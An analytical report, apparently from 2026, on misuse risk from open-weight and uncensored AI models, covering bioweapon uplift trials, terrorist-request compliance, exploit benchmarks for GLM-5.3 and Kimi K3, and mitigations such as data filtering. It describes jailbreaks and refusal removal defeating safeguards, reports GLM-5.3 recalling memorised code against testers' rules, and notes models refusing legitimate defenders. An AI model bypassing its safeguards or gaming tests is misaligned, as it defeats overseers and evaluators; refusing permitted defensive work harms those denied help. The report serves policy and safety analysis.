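Experts already have the practical skills that novices lack, so they may be able to use a model's advice sooner. As part of its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan dangerous biological work. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The test involved 33 people and no laboratory work, but the difference in scores was statistically significant.

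In the formula, there are far fewer experts than novices, but experts start with a higher chance of success (p₀). A model that doubled an expert's chance could therefore add more harm than one that doubled a novice's, because twice a very small chance is still very small. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic found concerning. Anthropic could see and block that use, but could not have done either if the scientists had been running a model on their own computers.

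Open-weight models are now more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. In July 2026, NIST judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, four months after the trial ended. Stronger open-weight models have followed. NIST's comparison covered programming, science and mathematics rather than laboratory assistance, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help a novice more.

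NIST also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models, but fewer than other Chinese models. NIST did not check whether the answers were accurate or test a version with its refusals removed. Removing refusals changes less in a model that already answers many such questions, so most of the added risk would come from the original release rather than the alteration.

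Even a large benefit in the laboratory might not raise the overall risk by the same amount. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They may have thought that few people want to cause an outbreak, or that attackers face other obstacles that a trial leaves out. The estimate is only a judgment, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths would rise in proportion to success in the laboratory.

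GovAI's post recommends running a new trial about every six months so that the evidence covers recent models. Without a new trial, estimates for late 2026 depend on tests of written answers and on a laboratory trial of models more than a year old.

### How models respond to terrorist requests

Most of the research is on biological weapons. For chemical weapons, explosives and the planning of ordinary terrorist attacks, the main public evidence is about whether models agree to help, not whether their help works. The largest test is a pilot that Tech Against Terrorism published in 2026, before its planned full benchmark. The organisation sent requests for terrorist assistance to 23 open-weight and four closed models and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

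The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of all responses gave practical help with weapons or mass killings that a normal web search would not have provided. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with around two thirds of those about avoiding detection or using AI to plan and carry out operations.

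When Tech Against Terrorism changed the stated purpose of its requests from causing harm to doing research, but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The student cyber-defenders saw the opposite effect, as claiming permission made refusals more common. The two studies used different models and subjects, so they could both be right. The higher rate for stated research is not necessarily a fault, since some people who ask about terrorism do study it, but an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher.

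Two of the 27 models were uncensored versions that other people had made and published. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, far above the 17% rate for openly harmful requests and about double the 42% rate for supposed researchers. An attacker who gets a refusal can also reword the request or try another model. Removing refusals therefore probably makes the most difference to people who state their intentions honestly and give up easily.

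Tech Against Terrorism also tried to measure what the models added to public information. It used an AI agent to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person might find in a similar amount of time, then compared the results with the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. Nine gave instructions that the organisation judged accurate and usable.

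This is a real attempt to measure marginal risk for a single answer, which the 2023 hackathon did not make. But one answer is a low threshold when each model gave about 90 responses on average. The comparison also depends on how well the agent searched. A determined person could search for weeks and might find a public manual that the agent missed, in which case the models would seem to add more than they did.

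The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism plans to test. Each test was a single question with a single answer, and the organisation regards its figures as minimums because a real user could ask again or follow up. Tech Against Terrorism wrote the questions, chose the standard for useful help and graded the answers itself, and it campaigns for more testing of this kind. The two altered models it tested are too few to represent thousands, especially as Sokhansanj's larger test found an average compliance rate of 80%. Both studies provide good evidence that altered models are much more willing to help, but independent experts still need to confirm the finding about how useful that help is.

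### Whether the information is already online

The most common reply is that anyone who wanted the information could find it with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues add that getting information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that governments may do better to focus on later steps. If they are right, an uncensored model gives an attacker more information but does not make an attack much more likely.

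Zhang and colleagues gave both groups internet access, and the group that also had AI was about four times as accurate. The facts may all have been online, but novices could not find, understand and combine them nearly as well without AI. The reply that the information is already online is therefore wrong in its simplest form.

Whether models help with troubleshooting is harder to judge. Someone working alone would benefit from an experienced adviser who could work out what went wrong, and no search engine does that well. In the laboratory trial, however, the models often introduced errors instead of correcting them, and novices could not always tell. Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors. An uncensored version might lose some of that improvement, because altering a model can make it less accurate on some subjects, but tests of general knowledge suggest that the loss is usually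 small.

Defenders of open models can also argue that an attacker needs tacit skill, which no model can simply provide. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this need is a weak protection because "tacit skill" covers very different abilities. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022.

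The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a teacher. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. Many people can evidently learn the basic skills, but combining them successfully is much harder. The comparison with university graduates is also less worrying than it sounds, because students have teachers and years of supervised practice.

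These arguments apply mainly to biological weapons. A person planning a shooting or a stabbing needs little technical skill, so a model would have less effect on whether the attack succeeds, but it might have more effect on whether the person attempts it. Tech Against Terrorism argues that a model can resolve a doubt, correct a mistake or seem to take the plan seriously, and that these small encouragements, which a search engine does not offer, add up over a long conversation.

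In the formula, encouragement raises N rather than p, and none of the trials measured N. The basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues showed that a chatbot can be openly persuasive, but persuading someone to support a payment is very different from persuading them to kill. Researchers could not ethically test whether a chatbot can persuade someone to kill, although they could study the chat records of people who went on to plan attacks.

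Running a model at home also lowers an attacker's chance of being caught, even if its answers are no better than a search engine's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people plan attacks with a closed chatbot and its provider notices four of them in time for the police to stop them. If all 20 used a model at home instead, 20 attacks would go ahead rather than 16, an increase of a quarter. The size of the effect depends on how often providers notice and report such plans.

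## Whether uncensored models help with cyberattacks

The open-weight models of 2026 can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In tests, unaltered models did this as long as nobody stated a criminal purpose. Removing their refusals therefore gives little extra help to users who word their requests carefully, but more to those who openly say they mean harm. By the end of October, there was little public evidence of serious attacks using these models, and defenders were using them too.

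### Why hacking is easier to test than biology

In hacking, a model can write a program, run it, read the error and try again by itself. The user's skill therefore matters much less than in the laboratory trial of novices, which had to measure whether people could act on a model's advice. CSET (2025) describes the field as "intrinsically digital", with a tight feedback loop between training a model and applying it. A developer can have a model practise on real software thousands of times, which is impossible with cell cultures.

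The results are also easier to check than those for biological weapons, because a computer can run an attack program and record what happens, while an expert has to judge whether a written weapon plan would work. Most of the tests below use ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed software and the official fix, and has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns partial credit for lesser effects and full credit if the exploit can run any code an attacker chooses.

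Security teams need much the same skill as attackers, because a working exploit shows a company that a flaw is dangerous and should be fixed before others. Hacking is therefore a fair test of both sides' arguments, since the same skill leads to both the harm that critics fear and the benefit that supporters of open models claim.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were concerned the model made advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to obtain.

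CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, tested GLM-5.2 on 30 questions with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but do not mention a crime, and it refused none of them.

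GLM-5.2 was well below the best closed models in skill. It scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April because of its hacking ability. CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than CAISI did.

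Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not gain full control on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20.

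The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. It had no active defenders, it did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers had built in a route through. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

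### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had trained it specifically to find flaws. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai then released the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted.

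On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete exploits without human help. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarised the figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
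| Full takeover of other open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The two models' results are too close to show that either was better. These rates look low beside CAISI's percentages because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI gave partial credit. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second test. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

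One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and produced a working attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulations. Simple methods got past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In a separate test, a copy of GLM-5.3 without its safety restrictions complied fully. Fasano and colleagues judged that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders can also benefit.

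Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open release. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, wants American companies to release more of them. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) noted that the dispute involves substantial commercial interests. Anthropic also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, and a match is alarming only to someone who accepts the company's view of how dangerous Mythos Preview was.

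### What other testers found

An earlier assessment by CAISI, which does not sell a rival model, supports the main finding about ability. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench and published its results on 30 October (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The institute gave each model one try at each flaw.

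| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the top tier, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 (52%) | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 (33%) | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 (21%) | 0 |

The institute's score for GLM-5.2 almost exactly matches CAISI's, which is a good reason to trust both. The institute's 52% for GLM-5.3 is also close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. This comparison is rough because the two organisations set up their tests differently, but it fits Anthropic's account. CAISI's result for GLM-5.3 was higher, at about 9.8 out of 16, because CAISI counted the best of three tries.

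Japan's institute nearly missed these abilities. GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 in its first run, far below its predecessor, because it submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings in the software connecting the model to the test, the score rose more than thirteenfold. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not prove the ability is absent, since attackers can also change the tools and settings. Britain's institute likewise thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open models can do.

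The scores may also exaggerate the danger. The Japanese test ran V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser, so a top score does not mean an attacker could take over someone's computer. The flaws were already public, and the models' training data may have included discussions of them, or even finished exploits.

Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found direct evidence of this second problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Recalling the original program can help a model spot what someone has changed, but it doesn't help the model find a flaw that was in the original all along. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory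 even when the testers forbade it. Memory can't explain the unknown browser flaws that Anthropic's researcher reported, although that was a single demonstration rather than a measured rate.

GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's test of whole attacks, completing three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but that it trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 seems closer to the best closed models at writing a single exploit than at carrying out a whole attack.

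### How much removing refusals adds

Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attacks. GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks either. Removing refusals therefore could not have improved these results, and might have made them slightly worse, since altering a model sometimes damages its other abilities. CAISI did not test an altered version, so its figures measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

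When GLM-5.3 refuses a request, a patient attacker can probably still get an answer by trying again. The lowest success rate in Anthropic's tests was 64%. If each new attempt had the same chance of getting past the refusal, at least one of two attempts would succeed 87% of the time, and at least one of three would succeed 95% of the time. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because a request that fails once is likely to be harder than average. But an uncensored model could improve on the success rate of repeated attempts only by the amount that rate falls short of 100%.

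Removing refusals makes a bigger difference for someone who states a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions, and the public jailbreaks did not help much. A beginner who asks for help to rob a particular company, and gives up after a refusal, would get further with an uncensored copy. So would a criminal who wants a model to work overnight unsupervised, since one refusal could stop the whole job.

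The difference Anthropic found between GLM-5.3 and Claude matters more than the difference between GLM-5.3 and an uncensored copy. Closed models run behind filters and account checks, so an attacker has to choose between a more capable model that the provider may block and a less capable one that nobody can block. Altering the weights does not change that choice much when the original model already cooperates. However, Anthropic's testers used simple methods, and other researchers have got past the safeguards on closed models, so the result does not show that closed models are safe from skilled attackers.

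A developer could train an open-weight model to refuse exploit tasks however the user words them. Removing refusals would then make a large difference, as it does for weapons questions. But until someone removed them, the refusals would also block people who need exploits to test their own systems.

### How far open models trail, and what they cost

AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking is based on two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

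AISI cautioned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Within five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The lag may be longer for whole attacks. The first closed model in which Irregular saw comparable progress was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about eight months before GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months falls between these two lags.

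Open models are also cheaper to use. At developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. For GLM-5.3, Japan's institute estimated $679 in usage fees for all 41 ExploitBench tasks. The model gained full control on seven of them, so each complete exploit cost about $97, including the cost of the failed tasks.

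In the formula for added harm, a low price mainly increases N, the number of attempts. A biological attacker would probably try only a few times, but a fraudster can attack thousands of small businesses and profit even if nearly every attempt fails. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe similarly argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. On this view, a moderately capable model that criminals can run unobserved matters more than a much more capable one behind a provider's checks.

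However, Saxe's examples of attackers directing AI agents come from Anthropic's reports of misuse, in which the attackers used a closed model. The examples show that criminals want this kind of help and could get some of it before GLM-5.2 existed.

### The reply that little has happened

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, answered the warnings on 6 October in an essay called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He noted that people had described Mythos Preview as a kind of weapon in April. GLM-5.3 had now reached the same level and anyone could download it, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He even argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather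 than a sudden break.

Lambert thought that people who wanted limits on open models were "set up to be wrong", because they had in effect predicted that current models would cripple digital infrastructure and cause unprecedented harm. Blanco (2026) similarly reported in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had yet publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

This is good evidence against the most extreme predictions. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals or banks across a country, people would have noticed, even if investigators couldn't identify the model. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. Five or six weeks is a short time for criminals to plan and carry out an attack, for the victim to discover it, and for an investigator to publish the details. Investigators also can't tell from a stolen database which model wrote the program used to steal it.

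In late October, a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including one called PHP2Shell and others in the programming platform GitLab, led people to call the month "Black October". Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, also suffered a major security incident. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but admitted to being "nervous" and to not being an expert on security.

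Lambert conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies look after software. Lambert also conceded that some safety researchers had described the danger reasonably, but thought others had not. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

Black October is hard to interpret. Disclosed flaws could rise suddenly because attackers were finding more of them or because defenders were finding and fixing more. Lambert cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were under strain and took this as a sign that the system was working. Cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so Binance's trouble is weak evidence about AI. None of these events is evidence about open-weight models unless someone shows that the people responsible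 used one.

A few reports connect open tools to real attacks. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model act on a computer, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this finding does not show whether the model was open or closed. Japan's institute mentions reports of attackers installing an open-weight model on cloud computers they had hijacked. Neither account identifies an uncensored model, and the attackers may not have needed one, because unaltered models readily comply with requests for help with cyberattacks.

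Lambert also argues that a successful test is only one step towards harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and make money from the files. However, criminals already have long experience of both, so the exploit may have been the hardest part for them to obtain.

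### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Z.ai defends its release by arguing that the world needs an "open shield" as well as open targets. It reports that GLM models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of these as medium to high severity. They include flaws in operating systems and browsers that millions of people use. Z.ai has also offered to scan code for volunteers who maintain open-source projects, many of whom could not pay for a security review.

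Hugging Face is the best single example of a defender who benefited. The company told Axios that it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after leading American models refused to help. As with the student defenders whose requests were refused, the safeguards obstructed someone who was trying to stop an attack. But Hugging Face used the ordinary GLM-5.2 and did not need an uncensored version. When the ordinary model already cooperates, removing its refusals adds less for defenders as well as attackers.

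Defenders can also get help without open weights. Fasano and colleagues say that selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That total is about four times Z.ai's, although the two companies may count differently. Such a programme gives defenders a head start, which a public release can't. However, it helps only the organisations the company selects, which may not include a small charity or a foreign hospital.

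Finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures a form of this danger by giving the model the fix along with the flawed software. A high score therefore matters most for people who update late. Attackers have little time to exploit a browser that updates itself within days, but a factory may go years without updating its software because stopping the machines is expensive.

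Researchers have not settled whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. CSET has concluded that there is no single answer, because AI affects many parts of attack and defence differently. Companies usually rely on several layers of protection, so that an intruder who gets through one meets another. CSET researcher Andrew Lohn argues that this approach may break down against attackers who can adapt and work on a large scale. The extra protections around a real browser, which the Japanese test left out, are layers of this kind.

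Tom Uren, writing for Lawfare, argues that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is an "unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer, and to put more effort into securing their own systems and those of companies than into compulsory safeguards and export bans. Less than five months separated Mythos Preview from GLM-5.3 in 2026, which supports his claim that the battle is unwinnable. Delay can still help, because organisations can fix many flaws in five months, and those that update slowly need the time most.

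## Ways to limit misuse while keeping access

Of the safeguards built into open-weight models, only filtering dangerous material out of the training data has withstood substantial retraining, and so far only in small models. Most other measures limit what developers release or who receives it, so they have to take effect before the weights become public. Filtering could also erase political facts. The main laws on AI do not distinguish removing safety tuning from removing political tuning.

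A good measure should still work after someone removes a model's refusals, and it should leave lawful information, including political information, available. The main proposals differ a great deal on both points:

| Measure | Does it still work after someone removes the refusals? | Does lawful and political information stay available? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Mostly, for specialised knowledge | Only if the developer filters narrowly |
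| Tamper-resistant training | Not reliably so far | It could lock in political tuning too |
| Testing before release | Yes, if the developer keeps a dangerous model closed | Yes, through other models |
| Vetted access | Yes, until someone leaks the weights | Yes, apart from the restricted material |
| Removal by hosts | Only against people who don't find another copy | Depends on which models the host removes |
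| Screening orders for DNA | Yes | Yes |

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a detailed public test of filtering. They wanted models with little knowledge of biological threats that were otherwise normal. To avoid handling real weapons information, they measured knowledge with a public set of exam questions on related subjects, such as the genetics of viruses.

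The filter had two stages. Llama 3.3 first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a simple program flagged every training document that contained enough of them. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then classify each flagged document as one to keep or remove. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

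They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on the filtered data. On one version of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

To test whether retraining could restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from relevant scientific documents. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid one of those earlier defences but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

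This is still a modest amount of retraining in absolute terms, and anyone who can retrain a model briefly can continue for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The public biology documents and tests they used were part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons information would probably be harder to gather.

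Filtering works much less well when the user supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Someone with the right paper, or a search tool that finds it, can therefore get around the filtering without retraining the model. Adding a second defence helped the models resist this, but no combination of defences held up when the testers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

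O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the text is easy to find, because a person could read it themselves. This is only partly convincing, because novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues. Help with understanding a text can therefore matter even when the text is public.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much weaker than today's open-weight models, and the attempt to filter gpt-oss failed. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of different sizes to know little about medicine by removing individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. The effect grew with the size of the model. Their largest filtered model predicted medical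 text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

### How filtering could erase political facts

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless substitute because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their results also show that filtering can remove lawful knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, and their answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct as those of unfiltered models. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall, so a buyer who tested such a model on science and general knowledge might not discover that it knew almost no medicine.

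A government could also require developers to filter historical facts out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents. The name of an imprisoned dissident and the details of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown fit this description. China's standard already requires providers to reject sources that contain too much "illegal and unhealthy" material, although nobody outside the companies knows how thoroughly they do so.

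R1 still contained most of the information it refused to give, so people could recover it with a jailbreak or by retraining the model. If DeepSeek had filtered those facts from the training data, removing refusals or otherwise changing the model's behaviour would not have brought them back. Someone would have had to train the model on them or supply them with each question.

A determined user could find information missing from a filtered model more easily for history than for weapons, since anyone can buy a book about Tiananmen Square. But most people would not know that they needed to look. A student who asks the model about China in 1989 may get a fluent answer about economic reform and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

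Developers could reduce this danger by publishing what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result. A company could list the subjects it filters and explain how it chose them without publishing the dangerous documents. Outsiders could then object if the list included labour protests as well as nerve agents.

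### Making refusals harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model keep its safeguards when someone alters its weights. Some versions protect the model's refusals, while others are meant to suppress dangerous knowledge so that retraining does not easily restore it. Unlike data filtering, most of these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material.

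None of these defences works reliably yet. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers have overcome even the best defences with far less effort. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five with added defences, and found that none reliably kept its refusals.

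O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping this would crowd out the truth. It worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. Even a successful version would be a bad fit for a general assistant, because it could give a biology student the same false information as an attacker.

Better tamper resistance would also create a problem for access to information, because a method that protected refusals in general would protect a refusal to discuss Taiwan as well as a refusal to help make a nerve agent. If DeepSeek had protected R1's political tuning in this way, Perplexity could not have produced R1 1776 cheaply. Researchers could try to avoid this by protecting only refusals on a few dangerous subjects rather than all of a model's refusals.

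### Testing the altered model before release

Developers can't rely on refusals staying in place after release, so they need to know what their model could do without them. OpenAI tested this on a deliberately retrained version of gpt-oss before releasing the model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss but did not publish comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues also call OpenAI's standard a moving target, because the company judged its model partly by the danger of other models already available. Under that standard, one careless release makes the next easier to justify. They want shared thresholds that do not depend on each company's own judgment.

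Such tests don't restrict political information, as long as the thresholds concern dangerous abilities such as help with a virus. They can still reduce access, because a developer whose model fails the test may withhold the whole model, including its ability to translate court rulings or explain history. People would then have to use a weaker open model or a closed one for those tasks. Filtering could let the developer release a version without the dangerous knowledge instead.

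The tests can also miss abilities. Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly missed some of GLM-5.3's because of a few software settings. Before release, testers also can't anticipate every tool that people will later connect to the model. A developer should therefore treat a narrow pass as a reason to wait, especially since it can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public.

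### Staged release and vetted access

A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners in the two weeks before it published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, and have no plan to open them to everyone after a fixed period.

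A staged release that gives partners the model two weeks before the public gives them time to find problems and repair some of their own software, but it does little for a hospital that takes six months to install an update. The restrictions have no effect once the weights are public, so the value of a staged release depends on what people do with the delay and whether the developer would cancel the public release if the tests went badly.

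Casper and colleagues describe ways to give people some of the benefits of downloading a model while the developer keeps control. One is to run part of the model on the user's computer and part on the developer's server, but the constant communication slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Another is to encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods work only on models thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Both options give less access than an open-weight model, which people can run in full without the developer.

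Vetted access would suit people with a good reason to use dangerous material. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict who can see patients' records. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company could train a model without dangerous biological knowledge, then let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material.

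The advantage of this second arrangement over refusals is that a jailbreak would not reveal the dangerous material to an ordinary user, because neither the model nor anything connected to it would contain that material. A virologist could still use the material after an identity check, and nobody would need a check to ask about politics. But the database would have to stay narrow. If a company put accounts of government abuses behind the same check, people who feared their government would be the least able to read them.

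Vetting is much less secure when a company hands over the weights. A single user who leaks them makes the model public permanently, so the company has to trust every recipient's honesty and computer security. If users only need answers, letting them use the model on the company's servers is safer.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from open release

After Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay in which he tried to estimate when an open release does more harm than good. The essay is about models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that releasing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which only well-protected closed models had this ability.

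Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought open release would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An extra 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the total of 100,000 implies an increase of about 0.3%, or some chance of pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that the figure is very uncertain because nobody knows how many people are able and willing to attempt such an attack.

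If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the expected loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that releasing the weights would add that much ordinary economic benefit compared with offering the same model through a company. Considering only these effects, releasing the model would do more harm than good.

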